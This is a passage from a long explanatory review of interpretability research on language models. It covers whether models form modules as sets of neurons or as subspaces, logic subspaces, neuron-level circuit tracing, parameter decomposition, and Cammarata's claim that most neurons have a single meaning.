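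In physical reasoning, there is some evidence that a language model represents quantities its prompt doesn't mention. In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-14B the positions of three masses connected by springs, written as numbers for 32 to 512 time steps. The model then had to predict the third mass's position over the next 32 steps, given the true positions of the other two. Its predictions became more accurate with a longer history.

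Song and colleagues took the running vector just before each prediction and compared every entry with the energy of the system, which depends on positions and speeds and does not appear in the prompt. Some entries correlated with the energy, and the correlations became stronger as the history got longer. They also used gradients to estimate how much each entry contributed to the predicted number. Entries that followed the energy more closely tended to contribute more, but entries that followed the position of the mass more closely did not. The researchers take this as a sign that the model does not merely copy numbers from the prompt.

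This is evidence about representation rather than modules, and a correlation with energy does not prove that the model represents energy as such. If the simulated springs lose no energy, the total stays constant within a run and differs only between runs, so an entry that tracks how widely the masses swing would also correlate with it. It would also be useful to know whether the neurons used to judge if a duck floats contribute to forecasting the springs' motion. A model could answer many of the everyday questions from associations between words, such as iron and sinking, whereas forecasting a trajectory seems to require something else.

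Research on models that predict video suggests that physical reasoning involves separate mechanisms. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports no evidence for a small set of physical variables shared across several tasks. An object's direction of motion and whether an event is physically possible were represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Language models may differ, since video models learn from different data. But the finding is a reason not to take the name "physical reasoning" to mean that a model contains something like a physics engine, with one calculation behind every answer. An overlap of 12.7% between physical tasks is compatible with a modest shared core and many mechanisms specific to each task.

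Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) came to a more cautious conclusion about language models as a whole in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*. They found that cognitive skills are distributed over distinct clusters of modules, but without the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems. They compare this to the brains of birds and small mammals, which have a more distributed organisation. The two studies use different methods, and their results may differ less than their comparisons to brains suggest, because researchers could liken a model in which two related tasks share 23% of their top neurons to either a human brain or a bird's.

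### Why training might produce modules

Han and colleagues offer an explanation for why training would produce these groups of neurons even though nobody designed them. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model has to parse the sentences, and it may also have to rule out suspects by deduction, work out a motive and judge whether a bullet could have come through a certain window. If the same neurons did all of this, two problems would arise.

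Separate neurons protect against two problems. The first arises during processing, when several kinds of information are active at once and corrupt each other if their codes are mixed. The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained had this problem when two overlapping features were active together. The second arises during learning, when a change that improves one ability also alters neurons that another depends on, so the model may lose what it had already learned.

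The learning problem can be put in a formula. Suppose training changes the weights by a small step that reduces the loss on task A. The effect on task B is approximately

change in loss on B = −η (g_A · g_B),

where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two losses and η is the size of the step. Take two weights, a step size of 0.1, and gradients of (2, 1) for A and (−1, 1) for B. The dot product is −1, so learning A raises the loss on B by 0.1. If A depends only on the first weight and B only on the second, the gradients might be (2, 0) and (0, 1). The dot product is then zero, and learning A leaves B alone.

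But the same formula also shows a drawback of separation. If the gradient for B is (1, 1) instead, the dot product with (2, 1) is 3, and learning A lowers the loss on B by 0.3. Two tasks that use separate weights cannot help each other in this way. Hinton and colleagues made the same point in 1986 with the network that learns about gorillas by learning about chimpanzees. According to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), Leng and Xiong found that the overlap between the neurons for different tasks is strongly associated with how models generalise and specialise across them. Training should therefore favour separation where tasks conflict and sharing where they help each other. Predicting the borders of the modules would require knowing which tasks conflict, which the 46-task study did not measure.

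The classic research on this kind of interference, from 1989, was also about networks that learn one task after another. A language model instead trains on a mixture of texts, with arithmetic, gossip and descriptions of falling objects close together, so damage to one ability soon raises the loss and training can repair it. Interference is still harmful in this setting, but the pressure to avoid it is probably weaker.

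The processing argument has a similar limit. In the toy networks, two features could share space with little harm if they were rarely active together. Mixed codes should therefore be a problem mainly for abilities that a model often needs at the same time. Language is the clearest case because every text requires it, and language also overlaps least with the other domains. The argument gives less reason to expect separate neurons for arithmetic and social reasoning, which most texts do not combine.

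Han and colleagues' argument about energy is stronger. The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy and can save some by keeping most neurons inactive, so some neuroscientists have suggested that specialised regions are a way to save energy. A language model's training objective does not penalise active neurons. If such models still develop modules, then modules can arise without a need to save energy. That removes one explanation but does not show that interference is the right one.

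The broader claim is that brains and language models arrived at the same organisation independently, as bats and birds both evolved wings, so modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. But the two cases are not independent, because language models learn from text that people wrote. People write separately about mathematics, physical processes and each other's feelings, so the divisions in the models could come from how human writing is organised instead of from a general principle.

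The choice of domains also limits the comparison with the brain. The researchers took the four domains from neuroscience and found that the models' neurons fit them fairly well. They left out abilities such as translation, factual recall and story writing, for which brain research offers no matching network. Three of the nine social tasks are about what someone feels, so emotion appears only as part of social reasoning. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner, and that placing them in a domain is a well-motivated hypothesis. A different set of tasks might have produced other groups, perhaps with no counterpart in the brain.

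If modules protect a model from interference, more modular models should learn faster or perform better. Han and colleagues leave testing this to future work. They cite an experiment by AlKhamissi and others, in which building brain-like experts into a model preserved its ability to reason and made it easier to steer. Preserved performance is consistent with modules being useful or with their making no difference.

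The interference argument also does not require separate neurons. Suppose the gradients for two tasks are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both tasks use both weights, but the dot product is zero, so learning one does not disturb the other. Mixed neurons can also carry separate signals during processing, as the example with s + t and s − t showed. In both cases, perpendicular directions prevent interference. Avoiding interference could therefore lead a model to form modules that ablating neurons would not reveal.

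## Modules as directions rather than sets of neurons, October 2026

In October 2026, Saha and colleagues reported modules that researchers would miss if they only ablated neurons. They argue that a network can be modular even if none of its neurons is specialised, because it can keep two computations separate by using different directions, each involving many neurons. They looked for such directions in recurrent networks, image models and language models, but they tested what a network could no longer do without them only in the recurrent networks.

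The earlier example of two neurons that carry the sum and the difference of two quantities shows the idea in numbers. Call the quantities a and b, and divide by √2 so that the change from quantities to neurons leaves lengths unchanged:

n₁ = (a + b) / √2 and n₂ = (a − b) / √2.

Later layers can recover both quantities, since a = (n₁ + n₂) / √2 and b = (n₁ − n₂) / √2. Deleting n₁ changes the recovered values to (a − b)/2 for a and (b − a)/2 for b. If a is 4 and b is 2, later layers read 1 and −1 instead, which disrupts both functions. Deleting n₂ makes them read 3 for both. An experimenter can instead delete the direction of a by subtracting a/√2 from each neuron's activation. Later layers then read 0 for a and still read 2 for b.

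### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues turn this into three definitions. They multiply a layer's activations h by a square matrix Q and divide the result into blocks:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest].

The first block should serve function A and the second function B, while the third keeps everything else. To ablate function A, the method sets z_A to zero and multiplies the result by the inverse of Q, which gives activations that the rest of the network can use.

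The levels differ in which matrices they allow for Q. For *unit-level modularity*, Q may only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons. For *orthogonal modularity*, Q may also rotate the space, which leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. The two-neuron layer is modular at this level. For *linear modularity*, Q may be any invertible matrix with a bounded condition number, which is the ratio of the matrix's largest stretch to its smallest across all directions. Without the bound, Q could separate two functions by magnifying tiny differences between them.

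Some layers need the third level. If n₁ = a + 0.6b and n₂ = 0.8b, the directions of a and b are only 53° apart. A rotation keeps its axes at right angles, so it cannot align one axis with a and another with b. The linear map a = n₁ − 0.75n₂, b = 1.25n₂ recovers both exactly.

Reordering is a special case of rotation in this broad sense, and rotation is a special case of an invertible map. So a network that is modular in its neurons is modular at all three levels, but a network can be modular at only the third.

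### Finding the directions and testing them

For the recurrent networks, the researchers train Q together with a simple linear readout for each block, minimising

loss = error on task A using only z_A + error on task B using only z_B + λ × penalty,

where the penalty keeps Q within the chosen level. This loss rewards each block for being sufficient for its own task, but does not reward it for being useless for the other one. The researchers test that separately, by removing a block at every time step and measuring accuracy on new trials. The test is not fully independent of the training, because they saved several versions of Q along the way and kept the one whose removal did the most selective damage.

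They summarise the result in a double dissociation index:

index = smaller drop on the intended tasks − larger drop on the other tasks,

or zero if this is negative. One of their networks receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal tells it which of the two to report. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over ten copies trained separately.

| Part removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
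| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. A perfect score would be 1, but guessing gives 50% accuracy here, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37 even if each removal reduced accuracy on its task to chance. Removing everything else harmed both tasks about equally, which suggests that the tasks also share some computation.

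In these networks, neither sets of neurons nor rotations gave an index much above zero. Only linear maps separated the two tasks, and they needed about 15 of the 256 dimensions for each task. Saha and colleagues also tested the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and did the same for colour. These directions accounted for about 77% of the variance in the evidence, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. So a researcher can read information from a direction that the network hardly needs.

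### Recurrent networks with different nonlinearities

The other recurrent networks were trained on eleven cognitive tasks. Ablating specialised neurons separated two unrelated tasks in the networks with softplus units but not in those with tanh units. Searching over directions separated the two tasks in both kinds of network. The table shows the index at each level.

| Level | Softplus units | Tanh units |
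|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

When the researchers trained a matrix to find a better set of neurons for each task in the tanh network, the index rose only from 0.00 to 0.08. With softplus units, the linear map did slightly worse than the rotation. Every rotation is also a linear map, so this result means the search does not always find the best solution. An imperfect search could also make the neuron scores too low, but the error would have to be large to explain the gap between 0.08 and 0.37.

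*The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) describes how modules can appear in single neurons when units output zero below a threshold. An input that signals the context then activates different neurons in different contexts. Softplus is a smooth version of such a threshold, so an input that signals the task can switch a unit almost off. A tanh unit has no such off state, because its output runs from −1 to 1 and it is most sensitive around zero. This may be why tanh networks mix tasks within neurons, but it doesn't explain why some of them separate the tasks by direction.

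### Whether a flexible map always finds a separation

A search over all linear maps has a lot of freedom, and some methods with even more freedom find whatever researchers look for. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved under fairly weak assumptions that an unrestricted non-linear map can match any neural network to any algorithm for a task the network solves. They then trained such maps on Pythia models with random weights, using prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Swapping activations through the map changed the models' answers exactly as one proposed algorithm predicted, although the models could not do the task. With linear maps, they came close to this result only in a fully trained model, so restricting the search to linear maps avoids the most extreme form of the problem.

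Saha and colleagues ran several controls of their own. For the motion and colour task, the learned maps scored 0.261 in this comparison. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. These controls rule out flexibility alone as an explanation, but they are easy to pass because a random map has almost no chance of picking out useful directions and shuffled answers contain no pattern to learn.

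Pairs of real tasks that overlap are a harder control, because a separation between them would be suspicious. One pair consisted of choosing the stronger of two stimuli and making the same choice with a delay between the stimuli. The network can learn both tasks, but the highest index over all settings was 0.052 with softplus units and 0.000 with tanh units. For another overlapping pair, in which one task also requires ignoring irrelevant stimuli, the highest values were 0.048 and 0.002, so the method separated neither pair.

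Image models gave similar results. The researchers repainted photographs in different artistic styles, then looked for one subspace for an image's content and another for its style. In Swin-Base, a transformer, images near each other in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share a style as images near each other in the content subspace. With sets of neurons instead of subspaces, the ratio was only 1.1. The separation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels. It also disappeared when they tried to separate an image's exact content from the digit it shows, which is impossible because the content determines the digit. Style separated poorly in ResNets, an older family of image models.

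### Syntax and meaning in language models

Saha and colleagues studied three small language models, Pythia with 160 million and 410 million parameters and GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion. For training, they took 3,900 sentence pairs from a corpus of natural paraphrases. For each, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a sentence with the same grammatical pattern but different content. For example, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" has the same pattern as "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting".

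One block of Q was trained to place sentences with the same pattern close together, and another to place sentences with the same meaning close together. The paired sentences differ in the other property, so each block learns to ignore it. This training rewards separation much more directly than the recurrent networks' training did.

The researchers then used 627 new sentences. For each one, they searched a subspace for the nearest of 71 candidates, of which one had the right property and 70 had the other. They scored the syntactic subspace by

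syntax score = (its success rate − the semantic subspace's success rate) / its success rate,

where both rates are for finding the sentence with the same grammatical pattern. If the syntactic subspace finds it 80% of the time and the semantic one 20%, the score is 0.75. The score for meaning works the same way in reverse.

| Model | Property | Sets of neurons | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
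| Pythia 160M | Syntax | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Pythia 160M | Meaning | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | Syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 410M | Meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL | Meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The test sentences were new, so the map did not simply memorise its training pairs. But a high score does not require good retrieval, because success rates of 8% and 2% would also give 0.75. Shared words may also raise the score. Saha and colleagues note that paraphrases often share many words, and that sentences with the same pattern rarely have the same word in the same position. However, they average each sentence's activations over all its tokens, which blurs position. The sentences about whales and birds share "through", "their" and "when", so a subspace that encodes such words could match the sentences without representing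 their structure.

The 627 sentences came from a brain-imaging study, so the researchers could also use each subspace to predict people's brain responses to those sentences. The semantic subspace predicted activity in language areas better than the syntactic one, and the complete activations predicted it best. This fits earlier findings that the human language network responds more to meaning than to form. The result also confirms that the two subspaces contain different information, but it does not confirm that the model uses them separately.

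The main gap in the language results is that nobody removed the syntactic subspace to see whether the model would start writing ungrammatical sentences that still made sense. The abstract describes syntax and meaning as dissociating "under subspace ablation", but Saha and colleagues measured retrieval rather than any loss of ability. They acknowledge that such tests remain to be done for both image and language models. The tests matter because, in their own recurrent networks, the directions that best predicted motion and colour were almost irrelevant to behaviour.

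The controls also leave a gap because they cover only recurrent networks and image models. If one linear formula can predict a sentence's syntax from the activations and a different one can predict its meaning, some invertible map gives each property its own coordinate. Finding that a linear map separates them may therefore show little more than that the model represents both. The scores after rotation are more informative, because a rotation cannot separate two overlapping directions. Repeating the test on a model with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders, would also help. If word overlap explains the retrieval scores, a random model might score nearly as high.

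Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, found a partial separation in a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They averaged the activations of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars". The differences in meaning roughly cancel, leaving a vector S for the shared syntax. For meaning, they averaged translations of a sentence into six languages. To remove the syntax from a sentence's vector X, they subtracted its component along S:

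new X = X − (X · S / |S|²) S.

This made sentences with matching syntax much less similar. Subtracting the vector for a different, randomly chosen pattern usually had a smaller effect, but in one version of the test that effect was also strong in the middle layers.

Removing the meaning vector left the syntactic similarity almost unchanged, but removing the syntax vector also weakened the similarity between paraphrases, so this is only half of a double dissociation. Acevedo and colleagues measured similarity instead of behaviour, and they removed a different direction for each sentence. Their result supports a partial separation in how the model represents syntax and meaning, but does not identify a fixed part of the model that handles grammar.

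### A behavioural test for logic

*Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, September 2026) measured what language models can no longer do without a subspace, though for logic rather than syntax. Kean and Boix-Adsera gave Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B short arguments and asked whether each was valid. In one example, the premises are that a desk is pink and that it is pink if it is cool, and the conclusion is that it is cool. This is invalid because the desk could be pink without being cool.

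At a chosen layer, they kept only the part of the activations h that lies in a small subspace:

new h = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ).

Here μ is the average activation on neutral text, and the columns of U are the subspace's directions. They trained U to preserve the model's answers to the logic problems, then repeated this with subspaces of different sizes. To ablate a subspace, they removed the same component and kept the rest.

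Qwen3-8B still judged the arguments well when only a two-dimensional subspace of its 4,096 dimensions was kept at layer 22, as did Gemma-4-12B with one dimension out of 3,840 at layer 21. Both models did much worse on factual knowledge, working memory and multiplication. Removing these subspaces instead reduced logic to about chance, while the other abilities and the prediction of ordinary text largely survived. The results also held for arguments with invented words. Because U was not trained to leave other tasks intact, these results are better evidence of a separation than retrieval scores are.

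Formally, this is a double dissociation, but one of the two parts is almost the whole layer. It is also unclear whether the tiny subspace performs logic or only carries its result. A separate classifier could detect an argument's validity almost perfectly by layer 21 of Qwen3-8B and layer 24 of Gemma-4-12B. Once a model has computed whether an argument is valid, a single number can carry the result to later layers. Removing that number would ruin the answers even if all the reasoning had happened earlier, in neurons that serve many tasks. The models need larger subspaces in earlier layers, which is consistent with the idea that the tiny subspace only carries the result.

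Kean and Boix-Adsera ruled out the simpler explanation that the subspace only selects between the answers "1" and "2". Most of the other tasks used the same two answers, and removing the subspace left performance on them largely intact. But removing a direction that only represents "this argument is valid" would give the same result. Problems that need the same inferences but end in another kind of answer, such as naming the object that must be pink, would help to show whether the subspace is involved in the reasoning or only represents its result.

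### How this fits with specialised neurons

All of this is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding of separate neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning. Because the levels are nested, neurons that can be ablated separately also count as separate subspaces. Both methods can find the modules in the softplus networks, for example.

The two studies of language models also examined different parts of the models. Han and colleagues ablated hidden feed-forward neurons, while Saha and colleagues used the output of the second-to-last layer, averaged over the tokens of a sentence. A transformer layer's output is normally the running vector, whose individual entries are less likely to be specialised, as with BERT's output vector. Saha and colleagues' low scores for "neurons" in GPT-2 XL are therefore weak evidence about its feed-forward neurons.

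The two studies also compared different things, since Han and colleagues separated language from reasoning, whereas Saha and colleagues tried to separate syntax from meaning. A model might have separate neurons for language but use the same ones for syntax and meaning. There is some evidence that syntax depends on identifiable units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues located the units that respond most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, and found that the models' performance depends on them. But these units may also help a model represent meaning, so syntax and meaning could still be separable only as directions.

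Removing the logic subspace largely spared multiplication, which seems harder to reconcile with the findings on the 46 tasks. Han and colleagues found that formal reasoning tasks, including logic and arithmetic, share many influential neurons. Both findings can be true if the tasks share neurons for some of the computation and the model stores their results along different directions.

Whether a module is a set of neurons or a subspace may matter little to someone who wants to change a model. In a brain, placing specialised cells close together saves wiring, and local damage can spare other functions. Neurons in an artificial network have no location, and Saha and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the right linear map can remove a subspace as selectively as a set of neurons. The difference matters more for explaining the model, because finding a subspace with labelled sentence pairs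 does not show which neurons write to it or read from it.

Researchers could compare the two kinds of module by searching for directions among the feed-forward neurons that Han and colleagues studied, using the same tasks. Social reasoning would be a good place to start, since ablating its neurons lowered accuracy on other social tasks by only 7.9 points. If removing a few directions lowered accuracy on social tasks far more and still spared physical reasoning, the small drop would be due to ablating whole neurons. If no direction did better, social reasoning might not be a module in these models.

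## The return to single neurons, 2026

Saha and colleagues treat a layer's neurons as only one of many possible sets of axes. Other researchers argued in 2026 that neurons are the right parts to study. Arora and colleagues, of Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, tested a practical form of this claim. Most researchers who trace circuits had used autoencoder features or whole layers instead of neurons, because they thought that models spread each feature over many neurons, which would make the circuits too large to study.

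### Tracing a circuit through neurons

The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues used four kinds of unfinished sentence, such as "The parents", "The secretaries near the cars" and "The athlete that the managers like". They paired each sentence with a version that needs the other form of the verb. For each kind, they chose neurons using 300 pairs and tested them on 40 other pairs. The score was the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

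They ranked the neurons by attribution, treating the same neuron at two token positions as two units. They then kept the top units, set all the others to their average activations, and calculated faithfulness with the same formula as Hanna and colleagues, except that the baseline is the score with every unit at its average. They also applied the formula with only the circuit's units set to their averages, and called the result completeness. For example, if the full model scores 5, the baseline is 1 and the score without the circuit is 1.2, completeness is (1.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Leaving backup neurons out of the circuit raises completeness, because the model can then still choose the right verb without the circuit.

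Arora and colleagues give two reasons why neurons had looked worse than autoencoder features. The first is that earlier comparisons had tested the outputs of the feed-forward layers, which Liu and colleagues called neurons, instead of the hidden units. Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than those made of outputs. They suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, which makes training more likely to line features up with those units.

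The second reason is the ranking method. They first used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the altered and the original activation, and the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the autoencoder ones. They then switched to a method called RelP. For each input, RelP replaces the model's nonlinear functions with straight lines that give the same output on that input, and takes the gradient of this simplified model. The feed-forward layers of Llama models use the function

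SiLU(x) = x × σ(x), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

and RelP treats σ(x) as a constant. At x = −1.28, for example, SiLU outputs −0.28, but this is the lowest point of its curve, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Earlier parts of the model would get no credit for what they contribute through this neuron. RelP uses the slope σ(−1.28) = 0.22 instead, which gives the true output when multiplied by −1.28. This addresses one of the causes of error that Kramár and colleagues had described, a slope taken on a flat stretch of a nonlinearity.

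RelP also treats the attention weights and the scaling factor in the normalisation step as constants. Where the model multiplies two numbers, as in a gated neuron, RelP halves the gradient for each to avoid counting their product twice. If the numbers are 2 and 3, each number times its gradient is 6, so without halving the total would be 12 instead of 6.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between neurons and autoencoder features closed. Those 200 are less than 0.05% of the 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. RelP also needs only one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues ran the final tests on the original model, so RelP's simplifications affect only which neurons they chose. They report the same pattern when they ranked neurons without using the altered sentences, and further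 support from two Gemma 2 models.

The comparison favored autoencoders in one respect. Unlike neurons, an autoencoder always misses part of the activations, and the researchers allowed the circuit to include that part as an extra unit. Arora and colleagues also point out that neurons are available at every stage of a model's training, whereas researchers have to train an autoencoder separately.

However, the 200 neurons only make the difference between a singular and a plural verb, and could not write a sentence on their own. The test left the attention heads working normally and kept neurons outside the circuit at their average activations, which preserved whatever they contribute equally to every sentence. Agreement is also an easy case, because the model has to carry only one piece of information, and Lakretz and colleagues found that a much smaller network stored it over long distances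 in two units. Even a circuit this small may be hard to understand, because each neuron could still have several unrelated meanings.

The second case that Arora and colleagues studied is more informative about meaning. It uses two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which a model can answer by going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already traced this kind of reasoning with cross-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues found a comparable circuit among the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which small sets of neurons represent particular steps, such as the step from a city to its state. Steering these sets could change the model's answer.

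So even in this defence of neurons, a step of reasoning corresponds to a small group of neurons. The group plays a role in one circuit and is far smaller than a module for a whole family of tasks. Arora and colleagues show that researchers can find such groups without training an autoencoder.

They could also use existing descriptions of the neurons. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to describe neurons and, in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, published its descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. Such measures can be too lenient, though, as Huang and colleagues had found when they tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL.

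### Weights and curves as units

Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, take the model's weights apart instead of its activations. They published *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* in June 2025 and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026. The general idea is to write a weight matrix as a sum of simple terms,

W = u₁r₁ᵀ + u₂r₂ᵀ + u₃r₃ᵀ + …,

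where each term measures its input along one direction r and writes the result along another direction u. Training looks for terms that add up to the original matrix but of which the model needs only a few on any one input. Each term is then a candidate for one mechanism.

A neuron is a special case of such a term. The second matrix of a feed-forward layer is a sum with one term per neuron, and each term multiplies that neuron's activation by its output vector. But this may not be the simplest way to divide the matrix. If two neurons have the same output vector, one term that adds their activations can replace both. The method can also divide the weights of attention heads, which have no hidden neurons of this kind.

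Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, does not expect researchers to settle on one unit of analysis. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he predicts that they will decompose the attention heads' weights and look for subspaces in the running vector. He considers the feed-forward layers already fairly sparse and tractable, which agrees with Arora and colleagues' findings.

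Some information has a shape that a single direction can't represent, which is one reason to look for subspaces. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes loops for the days of the week and the months of the year, and smooth curves for years in history. Suppose a model places the seven days at equal distances around a circle, about 51° apart, and a neuron's input weights point towards Monday. The neuron then receives an input of 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and a negative number for each of the other days. With a ReLU, it is active only on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. "Around the start of the week" fairly describes this neuron, but the model needs several such neurons to identify the day. A neuron can therefore have a clear meaning even when the concept a person has in mind is a pattern over many neurons.

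### The cat-and-car neuron again

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, made a much broader case for neurons in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes it at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata co-authored *Zoom In* and later started OpenAI's project to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, so he is disputing a view he helped spread. He now thinks researchers misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons. He blames ordinary problems such as poor tools, poor explanations and badly trained networks, and thinks superposition plays at most a small part.

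His main example is 4e:55, the neuron in InceptionV1 that seemed to respond to both cats and cars for no good reason. Cammarata looked again at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, asked what they might have in common, and decided that the neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while round shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

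Flames and pool tables are good evidence, because nobody would predict them from the description "cats and cars". Olah and colleagues had rejected a shared property in 2020 because images generated to activate the neuron showed separate parts of cats and cars, including legs. A V shape fits faces and car fronts better than it fits legs. If the neuron responds more strongly to a cat than to a plain V of the same size, the V explains only part of the response. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

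Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this general type, each detecting one pose in cars, dogs and other objects. He recommends describing a neuron without using groups of nouns. He also pays more attention to a neuron's effect than to what activates it, and thinks its function is often to open or close a region of the network.

Researchers who look harder for a common property may find one that has nothing to do with why the neuron responds. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, the writer Dean Ball imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things. These seem unrelated, but Italy produces all of them. Ball uses the example to support Cammarata, but Italy produces so many things that a long list of random products might also fit. A researcher would have to check whether the neuron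 responds to Italian sports cars but not to French ones.

### How a neuron might collect meanings

Cammarata calls the process that joins several meanings in one neuron "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense given the one before, although the first and last have little in common. Superposition, by contrast, would put unrelated things in one neuron because they rarely occur together.

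The usual rule for training a network makes such growth plausible. Leaving aside normalisation, one training step changes a neuron's input weights by

change in w = −η (v · G) σ′ x,

where x is the running vector the neuron receives, v is its output vector, η is the step size and σ′ is the slope of the nonlinearity. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the running vector after the neuron has written to it. If adding more of v would lower the loss, v · G is negative. Where σ′ is positive, the input weights then move towards x, and the neuron will respond more strongly to similar text in future. An output vector that helps to predict the words after "diy" probably also helps after "do it yourself", so training can extend the neuron from one phrase to the other.

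This suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. A neuron has only one output vector, whatever activates it. If its meanings come from generalisation, that vector should be useful in every context where the neuron is active. If they come from superposition, the vector will often be partly wrong for the context, and other neurons will have to correct it. Examples of what activates a neuron are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

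Another of Cammarata's examples shows how easily a researcher can overlook a connection. A neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few other symbols. When he decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led him back to "pr". In Base64, "pro" becomes "cHJv", and any lowercase word of three or more letters that begins with "pr" starts with "cHJ" if the encoding begins at that word. The neuron might therefore respond to "cHJ" as another spelling, without the model decoding anything. That still fits Cammarata's account, since the spellings share a use, but it means that "one concept" can consist of several patterns that the model learned separately.

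### What the audits counted

Cammarata also estimated how many neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, he counted "poles", the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. Qwen3 models use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two numbers. If the gate is 2 and the other number is 1.5, the activation is 3 and the neuron adds three times its output vector. If the other number is −1.5, the activation is −3 and the neuron subtracts the same amount. The two cases can occur on completely different texts. Neurons in GPT-2 XL have almost no negative pole, because their activation function, GELU, never goes below about −0.17.

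For the *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each of a model's 442,368 feed-forward neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" after each change. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Changing one neuron in either direction can therefore be enough to change an answer, but this doesn't show that the neuron represents the character the model claimed to be in normal use.

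Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B do a single main job, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the other 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models of up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but Hindustan Times considers it too early to tell whether the approach will work on the largest models. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis, and has promised a technical companion paper on the language-model experiments.

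The 90% figure and the 1.7% of neurons that OpenAI's project could interpret in 2023 do not measure the same thing, as thezvi points out, though many readers compared them. Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL, based on a random sample of 500 neurons, helps separate the differences between the two figures.

| | OpenAI project, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
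| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole |
| Criterion | Score of GPT-4's explanation | One main meaning | One main job |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

The first two results are for the same model, so cleaner neurons can't explain the increase from 1.7% to 70%. Cammarata had better AI tools in 2026 and used a different criterion. In 2023, a neuron scored lower if GPT-4 made mistakes in explaining it. The 1.7% was also the project's highest figure. Huang and colleagues found that only about 0.6% of neurons scored at least 0.8, so the choice of measure alone could triple the result. Sampling error explains little of the increase, because the margin of error for 70% in a random sample of 500 is about four percentage points.

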